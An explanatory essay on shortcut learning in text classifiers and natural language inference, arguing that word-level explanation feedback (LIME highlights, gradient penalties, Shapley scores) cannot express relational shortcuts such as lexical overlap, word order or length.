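# Text shortcuts that word-level explanation feedback cannot express

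## Shortcuts, highlighted words and how feedback changes a model

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Developers usually build one by collecting examples that people have labelled and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The procedure will pick up any regularity that helps, whether or not it has anything to do with the task. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the reason for it, and that stops predicting the label when the data change.

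A common way to repair a classifier that relies on a shortcut is to show a person which words it relied on, have them mark the words that should not count, and retrain the model with those marks. This can work very well when the shortcut is a word. But a classifier may also react to the length of a text, or to two sentences sharing their vocabulary, and then it is much less clear what the person should mark.

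### A shortcut that sits in a word

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The usual datasets have three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

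| Label | The hypothesis, given the premise, is | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | definitely true | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Neutral | possibly true | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Contradiction | definitely not true | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

The example comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 2015, which has about 550,000 training pairs. Its makers gave crowd workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Many workers seem to have written the contradiction by putting "not" or "nobody" into a sentence, which takes less thought than coming up with a different contradiction.

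Gururangan and colleagues found the traces with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training data, all in examples labelled contradiction.

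Cues like this let a classifier do NLI without the premise, which should be impossible. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most frequent label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%. In Román Jaimes's more recent run, a small neural network scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis. Negation explains only part of these figures. Other words are also cues: "sleeping" contradicts nearly any caption about an activity, and "tall" tends to go with neutral. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare.

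Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the shortcuts worse, at least with the models of 2023. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions. Classifiers given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written data, against 72% on the human-written data. Negation was again a clue to the label. In Mistral's hypotheses, the word "not" occurred 8,068 times, 94% of them in contradictions.

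A model does not necessarily use every cue in its data, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested directly which cues models use. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present as when it is absent. The researchers had a language model rewrite examples to remove a cue while keeping the correct label the same, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten cues that the data supported, BERT (a pretrained language model that researchers adapt to classification) relied on nine. RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on six, and three contradiction cues that affected BERT had little or no effect on it. One cue had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither model relied on it.

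Rewriting a sentence to remove a negation also changes other things in it, and when several cues occurred together, the edits removed them all, so the measured drop may overstate any one cue's contribution. Still, the difference between BERT and RoBERTa is hard to explain if counts in the data determine what a model has learned.

A word can also be strongly associated with a label without being a shortcut. In film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found sentiment words whose odds ratios averaged about 5, well above that of "never". These words predict the label because the task is about sentiment. Distinguishing them from shortcuts takes some knowledge of the task, which is the reason to ask a person.

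### Scores for words

A person needs to see that the model relied on a word before they can object to it. A *word-level explanation* assigns one importance score to each word of an input, and an interface usually displays the scores as highlighting. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used way of computing these scores.

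LIME treats the classifier as a closed box. To explain one prediction it makes many copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, with one weight per word, so that adding up the weights of the words still present approximates the classifier's output. The weights $w$ are those that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

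where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for copy $z$, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy kept, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of words with a nonzero weight keeps the list short enough to read. If deleting "nobody" regularly brings down the probability of contradiction, "nobody" gets a large weight.

For images, LIME deletes patches instead of words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint belongs to the whole picture.

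### Deleting the words and retraining

Their best-known demonstration on text used posts about atheism and Christianity from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to tell the two apart. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, which looks excellent.

LIME showed that predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore gathered a second test set of 819 web pages per class, where these quirks of the newsgroups would not help. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

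They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to repair the classifier. The workers were not machine learning experts and had no access to the web pages. One round went like this:

1. A worker looked at ten posts, each with an explanation of ten words.
2. The worker marked the words that should play no part in the decision.
3. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and trained the classifier again.
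4. New workers received explanations of the retrained classifier, and the next round began.

Ten workers took part in the first round, producing ten classifiers. Five people worked on each of those in the second round, which produced 50, and the third round produced 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose with every round. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work. Workers had removed about 200 words by the end, and they largely agreed on which ones, as 174 of the 200 were each chosen by at least half of them.

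The workers removed more words and got better classifiers when LIME's selection procedure picked posts that together covered the most important words than when the posts were picked at random.

In the same paper, the researchers also trained a classifier on data they had cleaned by hand. It scored 69.0% on the web pages and 88.6% on the held-out newsgroup posts, where the faulty classifier scored 94.0%. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the faulty classifier had the higher held-out accuracy.

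This loop was easy because "Posting" is useless for judging religious content in any document, so deleting it everywhere loses nothing. In NLI, however, deleting a negation can change the correct label. If "not" is deleted from the contradiction in the table above, the woman is taking money for her sticks, which no longer contradicts the premise. Gururangan and colleagues similarly noted that the artifacts they found do not make any single example incorrect, and that the problem is how the examples are distributed over the labels.

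### A penalty instead of a deletion

There is a gentler way to apply the same marks. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the marked inputs in place and penalised the model during training for being sensitive to them. Their importance score is a gradient: how much the model's output would change if one input changed slightly. Leaving out a routine term that keeps the model's parameters small, the quantity that training minimises is

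$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{task loss}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^{2}}_{\text{penalty on marked inputs}}$$

The first part, the ordinary one, is small when the model gives a high probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ to the correct label $k$ of example $n$. In the second part, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked input $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Unmarked inputs therefore add nothing to this part, and a marked input adds more the more strongly the output depends on it. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Ross and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to make them similar in size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments.

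They preferred a penalty to deletion because people's marks may be imprecise, and a soft penalty lets the model keep using a marked input if the task requires it. Each mark also applies to only one example, so a word can be penalized in one text and allowed in another.

The clearest results come from images. In one test, handwritten digits had a grey square in a corner, and its shade indicated the digit during training but was random during testing. A network trained without a penalty scored 55% on the test images, while a network trained and tested on plain digits scored 96%. Penalising the network for relying on the marked squares overcame the problem.

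In a toy experiment, small coloured images could be sorted by either of two rules, and the network always learned the one that checked whether the four corners had the same colour. Marking the corners in about a thousand images, 5% of the data, made it switch to the other rule. Having the same colour is a relation between pixels, but marking individual pixels was enough because the other rule used a different part of the image, so the model could ignore the corners altogether.

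Adding a penalty has since become the dominant way to learn from highlighted words, according to Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*. They write its general form as a classification loss plus an explanation loss, which measures the distance between the person's score for each word and the model's. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) sorted methods by how the feedback enters the model, including by changing the data and by adding a loss. They also describe EluciDebug, an older tool for sorting email that let users change a word's weight directly, which is possible only when the model is simple enough to have a weight for each word.

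*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) is a working tool that uses the penalty. In its example, a hate speech classifier treats the word "muslims" as a sign of hate. When the user clicks on the word and chooses to remove its importance, the tool sets the word's target score to 0, and retraining pulls the model's own score for the word towards it. Choosing to add importance sets the target to 1.

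The measured benefits vary considerably. The accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on one set of film reviews rose from 82.0% to 94.5% on another set, but fell from 89.1% to 88.4% on Amazon product reviews. For hate speech, using the same form of penalty to remove the importance of group names in all examples changed accuracy by less than a point on each of four datasets. These experiments used existing annotations and a list of group names to simulate feedback, so they are better evidence about the penalty than about what users would click on.

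### Where word-level feedback has a record

In both deletion and penalty, the person specifies that certain words should count more, less or not at all. This is *word-level feedback*, and its successes come from a narrow set of tasks. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies in which people corrected a language-processing model after looking at explanations of it. According to its table, seven studies collected feedback on words or word scores, and all seven dealt with classifying single texts. Five of the 15 studies used 20 Newsgroups, the dataset where the word "Posting" reveals the answer.

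Only one of the 15 studies in the survey covered NLI, and its participants gave feedback on training examples instead of words. So as of 2021, the survey included no attempts to use word-level feedback on NLI.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni doubted that word-level feedback would carry over to NLI. They wrote that faults in text classification usually come from particular words, whereas faults in NLI concern syntactic heuristics between premise and hypothesis, such as answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Word-level feedback therefore "may not be helpful". They made this remark in a list of open problems, without an experiment to support it, and it is too broad as a claim about NLI in general because the negation shortcut in NLI does depend on a particular word.

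The worry looks right, though, for the heuristics they had in mind. Someone correcting a model that reacts to shared words would see a hypothesis made up of ordinary words, any of which the task may need. Hartmann and Sonntag observed that highlights can convey only the importance of input elements, and they wanted a more formal account of what each type of explanation can convey. For word-level feedback, such an account would have to show whether marking words can identify a given shortcut wherever it occurs and still leave the model free to do the task.

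## What a set of highlighted words can and cannot say

A *feedback language* is the set of statements a person can make to correct a model. In word-level feedback, each statement is that a word should count more, less or not at all. A person can *express* a shortcut in a feedback language if its statements can pick out the model's cue on every input where the cue occurs, without also ruling out what the task needs.

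A statement picks out a cue if it applies to exactly the inputs that have the cue. "Ignore the word 'Posting'" therefore expresses the newsgroup shortcut. "Ignore the word 'not'" picks out the negation shortcut in NLI equally well, but it also rules out a word that the task needs. So word-level feedback may fail to express even a shortcut that depends on a single word.

The definition covers every input because people only look at a few examples. Someone could correct a model's answers on ten texts without removing the shortcut, and the model could still use the cue in an eleventh.

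Feedback can also remove a shortcut without expressing it. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues with small coloured images, marking the corners removed the shortcut, even though the marks did not indicate that the corners had the same colour.

### Where feedback can fail

A correction has to get through three steps, and it can fail at each of them:

1. The explanation does not show the cue, so the person has no reason to object.
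2. The feedback language has no statement for the cue, so the person cannot make the objection.
3. The update does not enforce the statement, so the model keeps using the cue after retraining.

An explanation can hide the cue a model uses, as some do with word order. BERT and most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that receives word order through a *positional encoding*, a set of numbers that represents each word's position. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of explanation methods, starts from the model's output and passes the credit for it backward, layer by layer, to the words. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed that the existing versions for transformers gave no credit to the positional encoding. They proved, in a simplified setting, that the resulting scores misrepresent models that rely heavily on position.

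Their own version treats each input element as a word paired with a position, computes credit for both, and adds the two into one score per word. A reader of the highlights still cannot tell whether a word scored highly because of which word it is or because of where it appears.

Updating a model with words that people have highlighted is also unreliable. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that training models to attend to such words could improve classification in a new domain, but that the results varied with the task and the type of model.

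The remedy depends on which step has failed. If someone has no way to state their objection, a better explanation won't help, and a stronger penalty will only enforce the wrong statement more firmly.

### The argument from unchanged words

The main argument against word-level feedback for relational and whole-text shortcuts is about the feedback language. It would hold even if every explanation were accurate and every update worked:

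- Word-level feedback assigns values to words, and does nothing else.
- A relational or whole-text shortcut can hold or fail while the words stay the same.
- Therefore no assignment of values to words picks out such a shortcut, because the same assignment fits a text with the cue and a text without it.

The premise about assigning values follows from how researchers define highlights. For a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$, Hartmann and Sonntag define a highlight as a sequence of numbers $a = (a_1, \dots, a_L)$, one for each element of the text and in practice often just 0 or 1. With $\hat{a}_i$ for the model's own scores, the explanation loss is

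$$L_{\text{EXP}} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \text{dist}(a_i, \hat{a}_i)$$

Each term in the sum concerns one word. The model's score for a word may well depend on the words around it, but the person can only ask for that score to be higher or lower.

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) gives an example of what highlighted words leave out. The premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed." A crowd worker explained the contradiction: "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." To train a model on this explanation, the researchers converted it into marks on "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". The marks include both activities but not the fact that a dog cannot do both at once.

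Pairs of texts like the following support the premise about unchanged words.

| Cue | Text with the cue | Same words, without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis repeats words from the premise | Premise: Dogs bark and birds sing. Hypothesis: Dogs bark. | Premise: Dogs bark and dogs bark. Hypothesis: Birds sing. |
| "Nurse" comes before "guard" | The nurse called the guard. | The guard called the nurse. |
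| The text begins with "sadly" | Sadly, the film ends. | The film ends, sadly. |
| The text has more than four words | It was very, very, very good. | It was very good. |
| The text is a question | Is she at home? | She is at home. |

A longer text contains more words, so for length "the same words" can only mean the same vocabulary. The argument still holds, because a list of words to ignore applies to both texts in the row or to neither.

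The penalty of Ross and colleagues applies text by text, so a person could mark "nurse" only where it comes before "guard", instead of taking the marks from a list. But each mark covers only the text it is in, and the feedback doesn't include the pattern the person followed when placing the marks. The effect on all other texts depends on whether the training procedure happens to infer that pattern, which it might.

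If the task does not need the words involved in a shortcut, a person can remove the shortcut by marking all of them, even if the marks do not express it, as the coloured corners illustrate. The argument therefore shows that word-level feedback cannot repair the model only if the task needs those words. For overlap in NLI, it nearly always does, because the words that the two sentences share are usually what both sentences are about.

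### Two models with the same highlights

A small invented example, not taken from any published paper, shows the problem in numbers. The premise consists of two words, *a* and *b*, and the hypothesis consists of the same two words. Two models score the pair:

- Model A outputs the share of hypothesis words that have a match in the premise.
- Model B outputs the number of words present in the two sentences, divided by four.

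Model A relies on overlap and model B on length. Both output 1 for this pair.

To explain the outputs, take *Shapley values*, a widely used scoring method that comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the $n$ words and the payoff is the model's output. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the words in the set $S$ are visible and the rest are masked. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

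$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the words. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure: reveal the words one at a time in a random order, note how much the output rises when word $i$ appears, and average this rise over all possible orders.

This example assumes that a masked word matches nothing and is not counted. The hypothesis still keeps its two places, so model A always divides by two.

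Under model A, each matched pair contributes 1/2 to the output. When the premise's *a* appears, the output rises by 1/2 if the hypothesis's *a* is already visible and otherwise does not rise. The hypothesis's *a* is already visible in half of all orders, so the Shapley value of the premise's *a* is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. By symmetry, the other three words also get 1/4.

Under model B, every word raises the output by 1/4 whenever it appears, so every word again gets 1/4.

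The highlights are therefore identical, although the models behave differently. Replacing the words of the hypothesis with *c* and *d* lowers model A's output to 0 but leaves model B's at 1. Adding two new words to the premise leaves model A's output at 1 but raises model B's to 1.5.

The person's reply cannot distinguish the models either. The four words have the same scores in both models, so the explanation loss on this input is the same for both, whatever target values the person chooses. The loss penalizes both models equally if the person asks for zeros, and neither if the person accepts 1/4 for each word.

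This happens because Shapley values take any value that arises only when several features are present together and divide it evenly among them, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. A word's half of the value from a match then looks the same as a contribution the word makes alone. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the similar example of $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, where all three inputs equal 1 and average 0 in the data. All three get the same Shapley value, even though changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ affects the output twice as much as changing $x_1$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes more generally that the method is conceptually limited for any model that does more than add up separate contributions.

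Other ways of scoring words would change the numbers in the example. Deleting each word in turn and recording the drop would give every word 1/2 under model A and 1/4 under model B, but an interface that scales its colours to the highest score would still show four equally bright words in both cases. Scores for pairs of words, such as those that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) propose in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, would distinguish the models, but they are not scores for individual words.

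The rule for masking matters even more. If masking replaces a word with a placeholder that still counts towards the length, model B's output never changes, so every word scores 0 and the display is blank, while model A's scores stay at 1/4. The two models now look different, but a blank display gives little hint that model B is counting words. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that different versions of the Shapley value can give very different results for the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the product of two features to make a related point, that what the scores measure depends on what a feature's "absence" means.

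*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. It covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some comparison inputs, and which treat a purely additive model one feature at a time. Shapley-based scores meet both conditions, and so does integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In any reasonably flexible class of models, such as neural networks, two models can have the same scores yet respond in opposite ways when a feature changes. In the worst case, someone who relies on the scores to find out whether a model uses a spurious feature does no better than guessing.

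The theorems assume features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so they do not directly cover words that are simply present or absent. They show that the explanation can fail, but this failure is not specific to relations, since the scores can mislead about a single feature too. To remedy this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and watching the output. In the invented example, replacing the words of the hypothesis would quickly reveal which model is which, but the person would first have to suspect overlap.

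### Finding a shortcut that someone has planted

In real data, nobody knows for certain which cue a model uses, so it is hard to check whether the highlights are right. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this by planting shortcuts. They took two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and inserted made-up tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data. They used three kinds of shortcut:

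- **Single token:** the token #0 or #1 determines the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if a third made-up token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers enlarged each dataset by 20% with planted examples. For the two-token shortcuts, they also added just one of the tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token was informative without the other. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word.

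To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, the researchers built test sets in which only the planted tokens could reveal the label. Every model trained with a shortcut scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance.

Precision measured how well an explanation method ranked the planted tokens above all other words. It was the share of planted tokens among the method's top one or two words, depending on how many tokens the shortcut used. The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets for BERT, using a strong configuration of each method.

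| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The size of the gradient was clearly the best choice for BERT, but not for the LSTM, where its precision on the two-token shortcuts was only about 0.5 and LIME and integrated gradients did better. Gradient times input had perfect precision for the LSTM on single-token shortcuts, but fell as low as 0.35 on a two-token shortcut. A method that finds one kind of shortcut in one kind of model may therefore miss other kinds of shortcut, or the same kind in a different model.

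The ordered pair is the most informative case here because its cue is a relation, the order of two tokens. The best method found both tokens almost every time, which is about as well as word scores can do. But a text with #0 before #1 has the opposite label from a text with #1 before #0, and the same two tokens are highlighted in both. The highlights would look the same if the order made no difference, so readers cannot tell from them that it matters.

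In this experiment a person could still repair the model by marking both tokens everywhere, because the tokens are made up and the task does not need them. This is harder with real patterns, which can consist of ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues mention film reviews that contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", which classifiers learn to rely on while largely ignoring the rest of the review. The four words reveal the label only when they appear together in that order, so marking "out" and "of" everywhere would also mark thousands of harmless uses.

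The researchers deliberately left out overlap and syntactic cues. They argued that word scores suit shortcuts made of words, and asked how easily anyone could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights. They also cited an earlier comparison by Han and colleagues, who suggested that highlights may not be enough to find artifacts beyond the word level. So the good results in the table come from the cases that favour highlights.

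In the experiment, LIME was better on average at finding planted words when its altered copies had a placeholder for each removed word than when the word was erased. But placeholders keep every copy the same length as the original, so with this setting LIME cannot detect a shortcut based on length.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) found similar results with planted names in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They made the names of particular actors predict the label of film reviews, then trained GPT-2, an early generative language model, on those reviews. When only 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the name of the actor associated with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points. LIME and a new method that computes scores from individual parts of the network both separated the planted names from random names better than integrated gradients did.

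Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names, and they warn that their method may mislead when a model takes the whole sentence into account. The model may then gather its result at the last token, so the highlight could fall on the full stop. The same might happen with a model that tracks length or word order, and the person would then see a highlighted full stop without knowing why.

### Reading many highlights together

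A person can compare examples with one another. After seeing fifty texts, they might notice that the highlighted words always come in the same order, or that every highlighted word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, automated part of this work. For each text they made a list with one entry for every word in the model's vocabulary, filled in the scores of the five highest-scoring words, and left the other entries at zero. They then grouped texts with similar lists.

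The method can find patterns that involve several words. The researchers planted a rule in which two made-up tokens together determined the label, and one group contained all 227 planted examples and no others. They also applied the method to 2,500 film reviews that a model had classified as negative. The highest-scoring terms in one of the five groups were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In this group, 98% of the reviews contained a numerical rating, and the group included half of all the reviews with one. A developer who saw this group could guess that the model was using scores out of ten.

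However, the lists do not record where the words appeared in the text. Ebert and colleagues say that their method cannot detect patterns that depend on word order, text length or a word's position. They add that it misses cases where only one part of the input matters, such as an NLI model that ignores the premise.

Someone who reads the texts still sees the word order, so this does not prove that people would miss a shortcut that depends on it. Neither Ebert and colleagues nor Bastings and colleagues tested whether people can infer a relational shortcut from highlights, and a developer who already knew about overlap in NLI might well recognise it. That developer would then know that the model matches words across sentences, but could still only mark individual words. People may therefore understand more than they can report through word-level feedback, which is a good reason to let them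 say more.

### Marking every repeated word

If overlap is the problem, the person could mark every word that occurs in both sentences, which would stop the model from using the overlap. In the invented example, the person would be asking for a score of 0 on all four words, which a model that matches words cannot produce.

But no model that does the task can comply either. For example, the premise might be "Dogs bark and birds sing" and the hypothesis "Dogs bark". Removing the repeated words leaves "and birds sing" as the premise and an empty hypothesis. The correct label is still entailment, but the evidence for it is gone. When every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, marking the repeated words removes the whole hypothesis, and these are the examples where the shortcut is strongest.

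Marking only one copy of each repeated word would break the match, since a match needs both. But if the person marks the copies in the premise, the model loses the part of the premise it needs. It must then judge the hypothesis "Dogs bark" against "and birds sing", which pushes it towards labelling from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues showed that classifiers that see only the hypothesis already do far too well on SNLI, and this feedback would encourage a model to use the same shortcut.

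A soft penalty reduces the damage, but it applies to every use of a marked word. The output becomes sensitive to "dogs" whether the model checks if the word occurs in both sentences or works out what the premise claims about dogs. Adjusting the penalty changes how much the model may use the word, but it cannot directly discourage the first use while permitting the second.

Word-level feedback also cannot state a rule about a relation, such as "mark every word that occurs in both sentences." A person or program has to apply the rule to each text, and the model receives only the resulting marks, without the reason for choosing those words. With a language that could express the rule itself, a person could instead tell the model to keep using the words but ignore their repetition.

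### Training attention on the words people choose

Another reply is that feedback may help without identifying the shortcut. If people show a model which words they would use, it may learn a better way to do the task and rely less on whatever it used before.

Stacey and colleagues tested this on NLI with e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which crowd workers highlighted the important words and wrote a short explanation for each label. BERT contains many *attention heads*, components that each compute a set of weights over the words of the input. The researchers trained some of these weights to match the human choices:

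$$L = L_{\text{NLI}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_{hi} - d_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{NLI}}$ is the ordinary task loss, $a_{hi}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to word $i$, $H$ is the number of supervised heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. The target $d_i$ is 0 for words people did not choose and equal across the chosen words, summing to 1. Supervising three heads in the last layer worked best.

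They trained on about 550,000 examples and repeated every run with 25 random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | What it contains | Ordinary BERT | With human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | Examples like the training data | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, matched | Another NLI dataset | 72.28 | 73.19 |
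| MultiNLI, mismatched | Another NLI dataset | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| ANLI | Examples that people wrote to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 |
| HANS | Examples where common syntactic heuristics fail | 56.83 | 58.42 |

The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI are small but solid. When the researchers shuffled the targets within each sentence, so that the extra loss term rewarded attention to arbitrary words, accuracy on these datasets fell below that of ordinary BERT. The improvement therefore came from the words people chose, not just from the extra term.

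HANS is the closest test of relational shortcuts, because a model that relies on shared words gets many of its examples wrong. BERT's accuracy there rose by 1.59 points. The rise was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers corrected for testing seven datasets. Accuracy was still only 58%, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%, so most of BERT's errors on HANS remained.

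The changes in attention suggest why. Ordinary BERT gave about 23% of the attention in its last layer to the premise, and supervising all twelve heads there raised this to 51%. Stacey and colleagues suggest that this increase may explain the gain on SNLI-hard, which makes sense, because a model that ignores the premise has to start using it to improve. But a model that matches words between the sentences already uses the premise, and training it to attend to "dog" in both places does not penalize it for relying on the match.

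Results on other tasks are more encouraging about human highlights. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained models to match human highlights and evaluated them on two tasks and six datasets. Accuracy hardly changed on data like the training data but improved greatly on other data. Some of their tests used sentences built from templates to check abilities in four categories, namely vocabulary, robustness, logic and the handling of names. None of these categories is about overlap or length, so the gains are evidence that highlights can teach a model something useful, but they don't show whether highlights can stop it from using a relation between words.

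## Overlap, subsequence and constituent shortcuts in natural language inference

A model that answers "entailment" because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words is following a rule. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described three such rules, which they called heuristics. To test whether models follow these heuristics, they built a *challenge set*, a set of test examples on which a given shortcut gives the wrong answer.

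### Three heuristics, one inside another

Each heuristic answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has a certain relation to the premise. The arrows in the table lead from premise to hypothesis.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" when | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
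| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete subtree of the premise's parse tree | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

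A *parse tree* is a diagram of a sentence's grammar that groups words into phrases and phrases into clauses. Each complete group is a constituent. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but do not form a constituent, because "the lawyer" goes with "near" and the senator is the one who danced.

The heuristics are nested. A constituent is always an unbroken stretch of the premise, and a stretch of the premise contains only the premise's words, so any pair that fits the constituent heuristic fits the other two as well. In symbols, let the premise be the words $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the hypothesis the words $h_1, \dots, h_m$. The conditions are:

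$$\text{Overlap:}\quad \text{for every } j \text{ there is an } i \text{ with } h_j = p_i$$

$$\text{Subsequence:}\quad \text{there is a } k \text{ such that } h_j = p_{k+j} \text{ for every } j$$

$$\text{Constituent:}\quad \text{the same, and } p_{k+1} \dots p_{k+m} \text{ is a complete subtree of the parse tree}$$

Overlap requires only that each hypothesis word appear somewhere in the premise. For a subsequence, the same $k$ must work for every word, so the words must be adjacent and in the same order in the premise. The constituent condition also depends on grammatical structure, which a list of words does not contain.

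None of the conditions refers to a particular word. To express the overlap shortcut, a person would have to refer to both sentences and the words each contains. The subsequence shortcut also requires word order and adjacency, and the constituent shortcut requires a parse tree. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly point out that an automatic search for shortcuts cannot express a cue that spans the premise and the hypothesis if it scores one word in one sentence at a time.

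The person giving feedback would also have to name the right heuristic. If a model accepts any hypothesis made of the premise's words, a correction about constituents is too narrow, and the model can still label "The lawyer visited the doctors" as entailed. If the model accepts only complete clauses, a correction about shared words is too broad, because it also covers pairs on which the model was not using a shortcut.

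### Why models learn them

The heuristics usually give the correct label. McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training examples that fit each one, separating those labeled "entailment" from the rest.

| Heuristic | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

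Because the heuristics are nested, each row includes the examples in the rows below it.

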